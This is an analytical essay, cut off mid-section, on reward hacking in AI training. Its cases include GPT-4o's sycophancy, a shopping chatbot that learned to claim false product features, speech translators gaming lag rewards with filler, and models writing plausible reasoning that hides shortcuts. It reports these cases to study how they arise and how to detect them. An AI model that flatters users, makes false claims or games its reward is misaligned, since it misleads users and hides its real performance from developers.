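People usually rate a chatbot's answer before they have acted on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

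OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

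OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the ratings. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much. The update also changed how the model used recent data and its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the update. The automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to them.

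*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of early ratings in a controlled experiment. In its main setting, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about the feature they need, such as a television's 8K resolution. The customer then buys one product or none.

The researchers could calculate how good each outcome was. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scores 1 and one that costs twice as much scores 0.5.

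Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples. In one version, it gave feedback immediately after the decision. In the other, which the team calls *hindsight*, it first saw how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the product had the required feature. The table shows the results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, trained with two methods. Ratings and outcomes both run from −1 to 1.

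| Method | Feedback | Average rating | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings but led customers to make bad purchases. Its average outcome of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed, since no other outcome scores below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one example, no product offered 8K resolution, but the chatbot said two did. The model trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

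The damage was greater with PPO than with DPO. PPO scores new answers as the model changes, while DPO uses a fixed set of examples, so PPO probably gave the model more chances to learn which false claims pleased customers.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Right after deciding, people rated the version trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the version trained with hindsight 3.69. Once they knew whether their purchases met the requirements, they rated the first version 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second. A test that collected only first impressions, as OpenAI's trial largely did, would have shown no meaningful difference between the two versions.

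Hindsight works because the chatbot can influence what customers expect but not what they find out. During training, the outcomes came from a simulation that didn't depend on what the chatbot had said. If the chatbot falsely claimed that a television had 8K resolution, the simulation would still show that it didn't. The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, the average outcome was still positive, at 0.12.

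The shopping task is unusually simple because the customer has one clear requirement and soon learns whether the product meets it. The team found that hindsight also helped in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, but acknowledged that outcomes that develop over a long time may be harder to simulate. The consequences of the personal advice people ask ChatGPT for can take months to appear and have many other causes.

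Recommender systems, which choose what videos or posts people see, have the same problem. A video service knows within minutes whether someone clicked and how long they watched, but it may never learn whether they were glad they did. Suppose two videos are equally long. The first is finished by 80% of viewers, but only 30% are later glad they watched it. The second is finished by 50%, and 45% are later glad. A system rewarded for viewing time would recommend the first, although more people would be satisfied with the second.

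### Cheap, early or easy

The table sorts these rewards by the three properties that can make a proxy attractive or risky. It leaves out Hibiki's original training, which used no reward, but includes the silence measure that Lee's team later used to choose preferred translations.

| What training favoured | Cheaper to score than the goal? | Available before the outcome? | Easier to raise than the goal? |
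|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed of code | Yes, but timing can take 30 minutes | No, the program has already run | Yes, while the checks have flaws |
| Prompt turn-taking | Yes, from the times of speech | No, the model has already spoken | Yes, by speaking too readily |
| Little silence | Yes, from the audio | No, the speech is complete | Yes, by talking too fast |
| Thumbs-up ratings | Yes, users supply them | Yes | Yes, by agreeing |
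| Immediate ratings of advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, by making false claims |
| Clicks and viewing time | Yes, automatically | Yes | Yes, by attracting attention |

All six rewards were easier to raise than the goal, but only the last three came before the outcome. This difference affects how designers can fix them. A better timer makes a false speed-up harder to get, so a model has to write faster code to earn the reward. A more careful rating form wouldn't help a customer who has no way of knowing that the television lacks 8K resolution. In Liang's experiment, the customer needed more information but didn't have to wait for it, because the simulation could supply the outcome immediately.

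## When is lost quality a fair price for speed, and when is it reward hacking?

A live translator that speaks sooner has heard less, so its translations can get worse even if nothing has gone wrong in training. Lower quality after training for speed therefore doesn't prove reward hacking. To judge the loss, we need to know whether the system could have gained the same speed while losing less quality, and how much that speed was worth to the listener.

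### Dominance and the frontier

One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good in both quality and speed and better in at least one of them. The systems that no other system dominates form the *quality-latency frontier*. Suppose translator A conveys 80% of a speech with a three-second lag, B conveys 70% with a two-second lag, and C conveys 75% with a three-second lag. A dominates C, so nobody who cares only about quality and lag should choose C. A and B are both on the frontier, and A is the better choice unless saving a second is worth at least 10 percentage points of quality.

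Training that moves a model from A to B trades quality for speed, which may be good or bad, while moving it from A to C lowers quality without any gain.

### Three ways to train ByteDance's translator

An experiment in *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* shows how much can depend on the rate of exchange. It involves the lagging reward, which the system receives for a whole passage:

$$r^L = -\max\left(l,\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k\right)$$

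Here $K$ is the number of audio chunks in which the system speaks, $d_k$ is the number of chunks it waits before the $k$-th of these, and $l$ is the longest average wait the designers consider acceptable. If $l$ is 2, an average wait of four chunks gets a reward of −4 and an average wait of two gets −2. Never waiting also gets −2, so the model gains nothing by reducing its average wait below $l$.

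The formula measures how long the system waits between outputs, not how far it lags behind the speaker. If $d_k$ counts the chunks since the system last spoke, a system that speaks in every chunk gets the best possible reward, even if it is always translating what the speaker said ten seconds ago. Filler also improves the reward. A system that speaks only in the fourth and eighth chunks of a passage waits three chunks each time. Adding a meaningless word in the second and sixth chunks cuts its average wait from three to one, although the real translation comes no sooner. Cheng's team reports that when this reward dominated, the model tended to produce trivial translations, and that adjusting the weights was "challenging and often ineffective".

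The whole-passage reward is a weighted sum of the lagging reward and a score for the quality of the entire translation. Cheng's team trained one version of the translator on only the step-by-step rewards and another on only the whole-passage reward. They trained the finished system on the step-by-step rewards first and then on the whole-passage reward. They reasoned that the step-by-step rewards, which compare each piece of output with a reference, would guide the model early on. Using both kinds from the start risked producing a model that did well on the easier step-by-step rewards but translated the passage as a whole poorly.

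In the table, VIP is the human judges' score for content conveyed, and the lags are presumably in seconds, the usual unit for speech.

| Direction | Rewards | VIP | BLEURT | COMET | AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Step-by-step only | 70% | 55.83 | 80.14 | 2.62 |
| Chinese to English | Whole-passage only | 67% | 54.05 | 78.46 | 2.20 |
| Chinese to English | Two-stage | 71% | 55.60 | 80.09 | 2.30 |
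| English to Chinese | Step-by-step only | 76% | 57.08 | 85.47 | 3.16 |
| English to Chinese | Whole-passage only | 72% | 58.35 | 85.70 | 2.69 |
| English to Chinese | Two-stage | 76% | 58.07 | 85.60 | 2.78 |

The two-stage model is 0.32 seconds faster than the step-by-step model when translating into English, with a VIP one point higher, and 0.38 seconds faster into Chinese, with the same VIP. Anyone who accepts VIP and lag as the measures should prefer it, however they weigh one against the other.

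The whole-passage model is harder to judge. Cheng's team interprets its lower VIP as a tendency to exploit the lagging reward at the expense of quality. But it was the fastest of the three, so neither of the others beats it on both VIP and lag. Compared with the step-by-step model, its VIP was lower by about 7 points for each second saved in English and about 9 in Chinese. A listener who would give up 10 points to save a second should prefer it to the step-by-step model.

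The whole-passage model looks much worse when compared with the two-stage model. It was only about 0.1 seconds faster, and its VIP was 4 points lower in both directions, so it lost 40 points or more per second saved. If each second of delay were as bad as losing 40 points, a delay of 2.5 seconds would cancel out the whole value of a perfect translation. Few listeners can value speed that much, so the whole-passage model almost certainly made a bad tradeoff. The exact rate is uncertain because Cheng's team rounded VIP to whole percentages. In Chinese to English, the true figure could be anywhere from about 27 to 56 points per second.

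The frontier also depends on who or what measures quality. In English to Chinese, the whole-passage model dominates the other two on BLEURT, COMET and lag, even though its VIP is the lowest. In Chinese to English, its automatic scores fell along with its VIP. All three models are on the frontier in that direction when quality is measured by BLEURT and COMET, because the step-by-step model scored slightly higher than the two-stage one.

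Each model in the table also appears at only one speed, so the table doesn't show how each model's quality changes with speed. *SimulPL* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared text translators at several speeds by changing how many more words each one read when it decided to wait. For Chinese to English, the SimulPL model scored 23.73 BLEU at lags below four words, compared with 12.05 for a fine-tuned model. At lags of eight words or more, the scores were 30.00 and 29.81. A similar test of ByteDance's models could show whether the whole-passage model would regain the four points of VIP it lost if it waited a tenth of a second longer. If so, training would have made it wait too little without making it worse at translating.

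### Where to draw the line

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes a practical sign of over-optimisation: the proxy reward rises from one point in training to the next while independently assessed performance falls. The paper warns that this sign misses some kinds of hacking, because an exploit may be present from the start or raise the proxy without changing quality. For a translator, "performance" also has to include speed, or every fair trade of quality for speed would count as over-optimisation.

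Skalse's definition has the same requirement. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average totals that a policy earns under each reward. In one of the paper's examples, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1 point. If its proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two earns twice as much true reward. In this example, a proxy can safely leave out rooms as long as they are together worth no more than any single room it includes. A reward for timing alone fails that test badly, since it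 leaves out the meaning of the speech.

Skalse's team proved that even among policies that score close to the best possible proxy reward, only trivial or equivalent rewards are unhackable. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when there are only finitely many policies, but training adjusts probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite set. The researchers call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition therefore identifies a risk in ByteDance's lagging reward, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular model exploited that reward.

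Under Laidlaw's definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls less strict, training counts as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under a base policy. For a translation model, the natural base policy is the fine-tuned model. On ByteDance's test of long Chinese speeches, the finished system had a higher VIP than the fine-tuned model and a shorter lag (2.58 against 2.82). Because it did better on both measures, no weighting of quality against speed would make this a case of hacking. The same comparison can't be made for the whole-passage model, because Cheng's team doesn't report the fine-tuned model's VIP or lag on the data used for the three-way experiment.

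A base policy can also provide a guarantee. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a lower limit on how much the true reward changes:

$$\Delta J_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \rho\, p - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and $p$ is the gain in proxy reward. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour differs from the old policy's. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.2. With a $\chi^2$ of 5 instead, the lower bound is −0.4, so the true reward may have fallen. The result doesn't cover a policy that does things the base policy never did. To apply it to a translator, you would also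 need a single true reward that combines quality and speed, which again requires a rate of exchange between them.

A model can be useful even when its speed doesn't justify the quality it loses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that falling short of the best possible result is different from doing harm, and they count performance as detrimental only if it is worse than deploying no agent at all. For someone who doesn't know the speaker's language, a translator that conveys 67% of the meaning is probably much better than none, but a fluent, confident mistranslation of a drug dose could be worse than no translation.

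### Rewards that leave out part of the goal

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when a reward that leaves out something valuable will eventually make things worse. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The proxy reward includes some of these attributes and omits at least one.

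"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could give up a little of it to gain more of a rewarded attribute.

The main example in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the system steadily shifts resources towards the rewarded pair, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls. When the proxy reaches its maximum, the rewarded attributes are at about 7.1 each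 and the others are at 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

A second, stronger theorem shows that the true value eventually falls below any level you choose, provided that an omitted attribute can go low enough. The theorem also requires a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is.

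In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that compactness alone doesn't show that things will get worse. In his example, $x$ and $y$ can't be negative, $2^x + 2^y$ can't exceed 20, the true value is $x + y$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. Optimising the proxy ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at 0. The true value is then lower than if both had started at 3, but higher than if both had started at 2. The lower limit on $y$ prevents further damage. Neth also argues that compactness is too demanding, because it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

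He proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds if some attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now.

This condition fits a translator rewarded only for timing. The reward omits content, and a fine-tuned translator that conveys most of a speech is better than one that conveys nothing, however fast. The theorem about unlimited losses fits less well. A listener can lose the whole value of the translation and be harmed by any false statements in it, but these losses are normally limited.

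Both theorems also assume that more of a rewarded attribute always earns more reward, but in ByteDance's system the time reward stops rising once a translation is on time, and the lagging reward stops rising at its threshold. The theorems also describe the result of optimising indefinitely, whereas developers stop training after a limited number of steps and often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

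Unlike the time reward, the whole-passage reward accounts for content because it includes a quality score, but it misses whatever the scorer doesn't detect. In the English-to-Chinese results, BLEURT and COMET rose while VIP fell. These results are consistent with a model that dropped content without the scorers detecting the loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy during training so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. Neth points out that this requires designers to measure how much every attribute matters, but they use proxies because they can't measure that.

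### Curves that rise and then fall

According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in language models in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human raters. As training moved a policy away from its starting point, the score this reward model gave first rose and then fell. The rise was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL distance, so doubling the early gain took about four times the distance. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar curve in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the one before.

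Quality can start to decline very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model with GRPO to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the final model got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

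This is much clearer evidence of over-optimisation than ByteDance's table, because the researchers wanted correct answers and the model gave fewer of them without gaining anything valuable in return. For a translator, the curve would have to show the combined value of quality and speed, and its peak would depend on how much quality the listener would give up for speed. Someone who needs every detail would want to stop training for speed earlier than someone who needs to join in a live discussion.

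### Who decides what a second is worth?

Professional interpreters routinely give up some quality for speed. Wein and colleagues compared interpreters' English versions of Italian speeches in the European Parliament with Google's translations of the written transcripts. Raters found that 350 of the interpreters' 590 sentences didn't convey the full meaning, compared with 133 of Google's. Google's system had the complete text and no time pressure, so part of the difference probably comes from interpreting live.

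Many of the 350 sentences may still have served listeners well. Raters could give the second-highest of four grades to a sentence that left out only inessential content, and the interpreters averaged close to that grade, at 3.17 out of 4. One interpreter, translating a speech about a waste crisis in Naples into English, dropped a long comparison with recycling in the rest of Italy but kept the main accusation, that local officials were responsible and organised crime was profiting.

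Other departures from the original were mistakes. One interpreter rendered a "turning point" in negotiations as "crossroads". Wein's team blamed the low grades on dropped content and the mental strain of the work, and advised against using existing interpretations as reference translations. Interpreters' omissions are therefore an unreliable guide to what a machine may leave out.

Automatic scorers can't settle whether lost quality is an acceptable trade for speed or a sign of reward hacking. Wein's team found that condensed translations got lower MetricX scores, but the researchers couldn't be sure that the shorter versions kept everything important, so the lower scores may be partly deserved.

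Yu and colleagues drew five listener preferences from earlier research: accurate and fluent translation, word order close to the speaker's, key points rather than every detail, simple sentences, and no unnecessary delay. They instructed GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write translations that followed the first four, and people with interpreting qualifications revised those in the test set. Professional interpreters compared samples of the new translations with the original reference translations and preferred the new ones 58% to 63% of the time, depending on the languages. Because the judges were interpreters rather than ordinary listeners, and compared finished texts, the result doesn't show how much content an audience would give up to shorten the delay by a second.

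Yu's team also measured the preference for key points by dividing the length of the translation by the length of the source. Lower was better, so a translator that said nothing would get a perfect score. Like ByteDance's time reward, this measure can't distinguish a good summary from an incomplete translation.

Engineers often choose by hand a number that sets how much quality to trade for speed, and its effect can be hard to predict. Yu's team introduced a weight, $\alpha$, to encourage the model to translate as much as it could from the words it had received so far. In the final training formula, however, $\alpha$ acts as a threshold that the model's confidence in a word must exceed before it learns to write that word without waiting. The team tried values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. At 0, the translations got somewhat worse. At 10, the model kept waiting for more words, the opposite of the intended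 effect.

Normalisation can also change the rate at which quality is traded for speed during training. ByteDance's system divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding them. If the weights are equal and the standard deviations are 2 points for quality and 0.5 chunks for the average wait, waiting one chunk less is worth 4 points of quality. If the model's waits become more uniform and their standard deviation falls to 0.1, one chunk is worth 20 points, even though the weights are the same. Late in training, the model could therefore give up more quality for speed than its designers would have accepted at the start.

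By ByteDance's own standards, the whole-passage model's extra speed was worth little. Cheng's team uses three seconds as the typical lag of a human interpreter, and the two-stage model was already faster than that in both directions. In the team's human evaluation of spoken output, a fragment counts as valid only if its delay is acceptable for effective communication, and a tenth of a second would rarely change that judgment. The whole-passage model therefore made a bad trade, giving up four points of VIP for almost no benefit. The cause of the lost quality is unclear. The model may have added filler to reduce its measured waits, or it may have translated too early and guessed wrong more often. Cheng's team quotes none of the model's translations, so readers can't tell which.

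## How can the exploit be detected during training?

Reward hacking raises the reward, so a graph of the average total reward looks as good when a model is exploiting the reward as when it is improving at the real task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends that developers record measures of the real task separately from the reward. Some of these measures take almost no effort and can run from the first training step, while others need people to carry them out.

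### Separate curves and simple counts

The easiest check is to plot each reward term separately. In NVIDIA's mathematics experiment, the brevity reward reached its maximum while correctness dipped, which a plot of only the total reward would have obscured. The curves have to show raw scores, because GRPO's normalised rewards average zero in every group, so their mean can't change. Caps on rewards also hide changes. ByteDance's time reward doesn't fall when a translation is too short, so its curve would stay flat as the translator left out more and more of the content, while a curve of the duration ratio would fall.

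Even accurate training curves don't show whether the policy has given up too much quality for speed. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) treats hacking as a property of the combined reward rather than of any single term. On this view, every term can be sound while the rule for combining them gives speed too much weight.

The next check is to track counts that no reward term uses. For a speech translator, these include tokens, seconds of audio, empty outputs and repeated phrases. Recording several of them helps, since the time reward cut the audio of ByteDance's translator much more than its tokens. In *SimPOTrans*, Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) measure repetition as the share of short word sequences in one piece of output that also appeared in the previous piece. Repeating the previous piece was the most frequent error they saw when their model learned to translate unfinished sentences. The program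 that Ouyang and colleagues use to match output sentences with reference sentences also gives the number of source sentences with no translation and the number of translated sentences with no source.

Such counts catch only the exploits that someone thought to look for. Many teams also track the KL divergence from the starting model as a more general check. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that this number adds up all changes in behaviour, good or bad. A model can learn to flatter its users with little effect on the total.

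### Values that are too good, and averages that hide failures

A value that no system doing the real task could reach is a clear warning of an exploit. In *SeqPO-SiMT*, the lag fell below zero when the model learned to write junk. A negative lag on one sentence may only reflect a wordy translation, but a negative average over many sentences needs an explanation. The absence of impossible values proves little, because some lag formulas, such as DAL, can't go below zero even for junk.

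Suspiciously good quality scores can also reveal the exploit. Ouyang's team trained one version of its translator with an older matching program, which pairs every reference sentence with some piece of the output, however unrelated. Given "There is a technique element too", this version produced the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX scored that at −0.53 on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. A longer string of similar phrases got −0.83. The team's finished model averaged −3.21 in a comparison of reward designs, so the nonsense scored better than its typical real translation. Inspecting every output that scored above −1 would have exposed the problem, but it would also have flagged many short sentences that the model had translated well.

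Average quality can rise or hold steady while many individual answers get worse. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images and had a larger model compare their answers from before and after training. With one reward, the average quality of their biggest model rose by 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, yet 26.4% of its answers got worse. A smaller model's average rose by only 0.01 points, and 41.7% of its answers got worse. A team can detect this by comparing earlier and later outputs for the same inputs and recording the share that declined. It should also record extremes, such as the length of the longest answers, which increased late in NVIDIA's GRPO run.

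### A score kept out of training

*Better Call Reward* computed a second score for every legal answer at every step but did not use it in the update. This score showed accuracy falling while the proxy rose. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a vision-language model judged whether an agent had completed an assembly task. The judged reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task, because the judge often reported success too early.

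In both cases the researchers had something close to the true answer. A translation team doesn't, so it needs a scorer whose mistakes differ from those of the scorer used in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* advises researchers to state what their independent score measures. It gives the example of a system that looked for defects and explained its findings to an automatic judge. After a change to the system's prompt, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system had adopted words that made the judge more likely to pass them. Its precision in identifying defects did not change, so a team that waited for its independent score to fall would have missed this exploit.

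A held-out score also becomes less independent once a team uses it to make decisions. If researchers stop training when the score peaks, or pick the version that scores highest, they select for that score's errors too. Ouyang's team kept the version whose quality reward was highest on validation data, so they used MetricX both to train the model and to choose which version to test.

Teams can also test the scorer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a method by Shihab and colleagues that changes either the formatting or the meaning of a model's outputs during training. If the score responds more to formatting, recent gains may not reflect better outputs. With a translation model, a team could delete a clause or a "not" and see whether the quality score drops.

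### Reading outputs and asking people

*SeqPO-SiMT* identified the junk tokens by reading translations. This exposes nonsense quickly but can miss rare failures. If 6% of translations leave something out, a person who reads 20 random ones has a 29% chance of seeing no omissions, and a person who reads 50 has about a 5% chance. The reader also needs the source text, because a translation that omits a clause may still be fluent.

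Polished output can also hide exploits. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes models that found an answer by a shortcut and wrote plausible reasoning that concealed it. Accuracy rose sharply on the training problems but stalled on test problems, so comparing the two curves exposed the shortcut. It makes sense to read some outputs at random and some whose reward has risen most since the start of training, because those are more likely to contain exploits.

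Human ratings are more reliable if the raters don't know which system produced which output. There also need to be many ratings. Kyutai's *Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation Without Aligned Data* (2026) lists 20 raters, 50 samples per model and five comparisons per rater for a live translator called Hibiki-Zero. If that means 100 comparisons in all, a 55% to 45% preference could easily be chance.

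The question raters are asked matters as much as the number of raters. People who judge only how natural a translation sounds can prefer one that leaves out content. In ByteDance's English-to-Chinese comparison, VIP, a human rating of content, fell while the automatic metrics BLEURT and COMET rose. A team can't collect VIP ratings at every training step, but it could collect them for the starting model and a few later versions.

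### Does a falling BLEU score mean reward hacking?

Two research groups trained live translators in 2026 and saw neural quality scores rise while BLEU fell. They drew opposite conclusions.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score used as the reward | MetricX | COMET |
| Other things rewarded | Short lag | Following the source's word order, avoiding repetition |
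| Scores that also improved | COMET, BLEURT | MetricX |
| BLEU | Lower | Substantially lower |
| Researchers' explanation | Possible reward hacking | Legitimate rewording |

BLEU sometimes fell only slightly. In one of Ouyang's comparisons, it fell from 44.5 to 43.4 after reinforcement learning, while COMET rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The researchers still suspected reward hacking and thought Gemini's scores supported this.

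Tan and colleagues point out that BLEU penalises interpreters for deliberately keeping the word order of the source language. Written Chinese usually puts a reason first, as in "because it rained, we left early". An interpreter who hears "we left early because it rained" can keep the English order and start speaking sooner. The meaning is the same, but the translation shares fewer word sequences with a reference in the usual order. In their English-to-Chinese example, the model before reinforcement learning stayed close to the reference and scored 54.2, while the trained model conveyed the core meaning in an order closer to the English and scored 30.8.

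This explanation is plausible, since BLEU would fall in this way if the model had learned to reword well. But BLEU would also fall if the model had learned to leave things out, so we need to check whether the other evidence distinguishes between the two.

Tan's team trained on COMET and calls MetricX an independent measure. MetricX is a separate program, so the rise in its score rules out an exploit that works only on COMET. But both scorers learned from human ratings, probably from overlapping collections, and may share weaknesses. Ouyang's team trained on MetricX and checked with COMET, and both scores rose there too. Either both models improved or both scorers reward the same flaws. Gemini is a somewhat more independent check because it is a general language model, not a network trained to reproduce translation ratings, and its assessment was less favourable.

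The other evidence from Tan's team concerns word order. Software pairs each source word with its translation, and the score is

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the words' positions in the two sentences. A translation in exactly the source's order scores 1. The score rose over the course of training in all three languages that the team tested, but the final stage of training penalises any score below 0.9, so some of this rise is only the reward doing its job.

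Omission can also raise the word-order score, because a missing word has no pair and drops out of the calculation. If the second word of a five-word source sentence has to come last in the translation, the correlation is 0.4 and the score is 0.7, which lowers the reward by 0.04 after weighting. If the model skips that word, the other four are in perfect order and the penalty disappears. Skipping the word therefore raises the total reward whenever it lowers COMET, which runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.04. A rising word-order score is thus compatible with both explanations.

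Tan's explanation also fits Ouyang's model poorly. Ouyang and colleagues compared 100 of its outputs with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. In 28 cases, Ouyang's model had waited for more context and produced smoother phrasing with more natural word order, which should usually bring a translation nearer to the reference. In another 10, it was more faithful to the source, for example translating "counterfactual" correctly where the earlier model had written "contract template". In 6, it left something out, which the researchers attribute to MetricX's bias towards fluency.

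On these figures, most of the changes that the team classified were improvements. Even one of the omissions is less clearly an error than it looks. The speaker said that part of a program "may contain errors as they are grayed out", and the new model dropped the reason. The old model had mistranslated it as something like "as they are big nodes". A listener might prefer the omission to a false statement, but BLEU can't distinguish between the two.

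However, the researchers made this comparison themselves and don't describe it as blind. With 6 omissions in 100 outputs, the true rate could be about 2% to 13%. They also hired people to give VIP ratings, but only for models trained with different quality rewards. MetricX was the best of the four rewards tested, but these ratings can't show whether training with it improved on the fine-tuned model. Tan's team reports no human ratings.

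The missing experiment is a simple blind rating of each model before and after reinforcement learning, at about the same lag, by people who understand both languages. They would mark every fragment as conveyed, distorted or missing. If Tan's team is right, the share conveyed should hold steady or rise, and BLEU should fall mainly in sentences whose word order changed. If the model is hacking its reward, missing and distorted fragments should become more common even as fluency improves.

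A cheaper test would use reference translations that follow the speaker's word order, like those Yu and colleagues commissioned for *SimulPL*. If reordering caused the fall in BLEU, most of the fall should disappear with these references. Until someone runs either test, the caution of Ouyang's team seems better founded than the claim that the *SimPOTrans* model only reworded, which rests on a few examples and a score the model was trained to raise. Ouyang's model probably did improve overall, with some additional omissions.

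### Exploiting a reward, or following one that never tracked the goal

When quality falls during training, the team needs to find out whether the reward ever tracked the goal. If it did at first but stopped as the model found an exploit, ending training earlier might keep most of the gain. If the reward favored worse outputs from the start, there is no gain to keep by stopping earlier.

The experiments by Yao and colleagues include both situations. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, or refuse if the request was risky. One reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusing. As the smallest model's reward rose, its quality fell steadily, ending 0.98 points lower on the ten-point scale. The judge classed 42.6% of its outputs as reward hacking.

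The rate of blatant exploits fell to 18.3% with the largest model, but the reward still made 54.9% of its answers worse than they were before reinforcement learning. Also rewarding words that matched a reference answer raised average quality at every model size.

A reward can also be nearly irrelevant to the goal. On questions about charts, a reward for formatting alone grew to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy grew to only 1.1 times. The answers had no serious problems, but anyone judging by the reward curve would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

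Yao's team introduced the *Newly Rewarded Failure Rate* to separate failures caused by training from those the model already had. It is the share of hacks among outputs that score higher on the proxy than the fine-tuned model's output for the same input. Suppose the trained model scores higher on 40 inputs out of 100, and 24 of those 40 outputs are hacks, as are 6 of the other 60. The newly rewarded rate is 60%, against 30% overall, so the gains in reward are concentrated in the failures. Yao's team found that the newly rewarded rate exceeded the overall rate for both rewards in their smallest and largest models.

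The paper concludes that training created failures. Its measure supports this but doesn't quite prove it, because it doesn't check whether the fine-tuned model had already failed on the same input. If it had, training may only have made an existing failure score better. Recording the judge's verdict on both models' outputs would show which happened.

Adding a check to the reward reduced hacking in one case and increased it in another. When the team used keyword matching to reward answers that mentioned things in the image, hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every model size. On the chart questions, a similar reward judged by a vision-language model cut hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, though the two versions ran on different tasks. The judge that produced all these quality figures belongs to the same Qwen3-VL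 family as the models being trained, and people did not verify its verdicts on a large scale.

### Penalising flagged outputs or leaving them out

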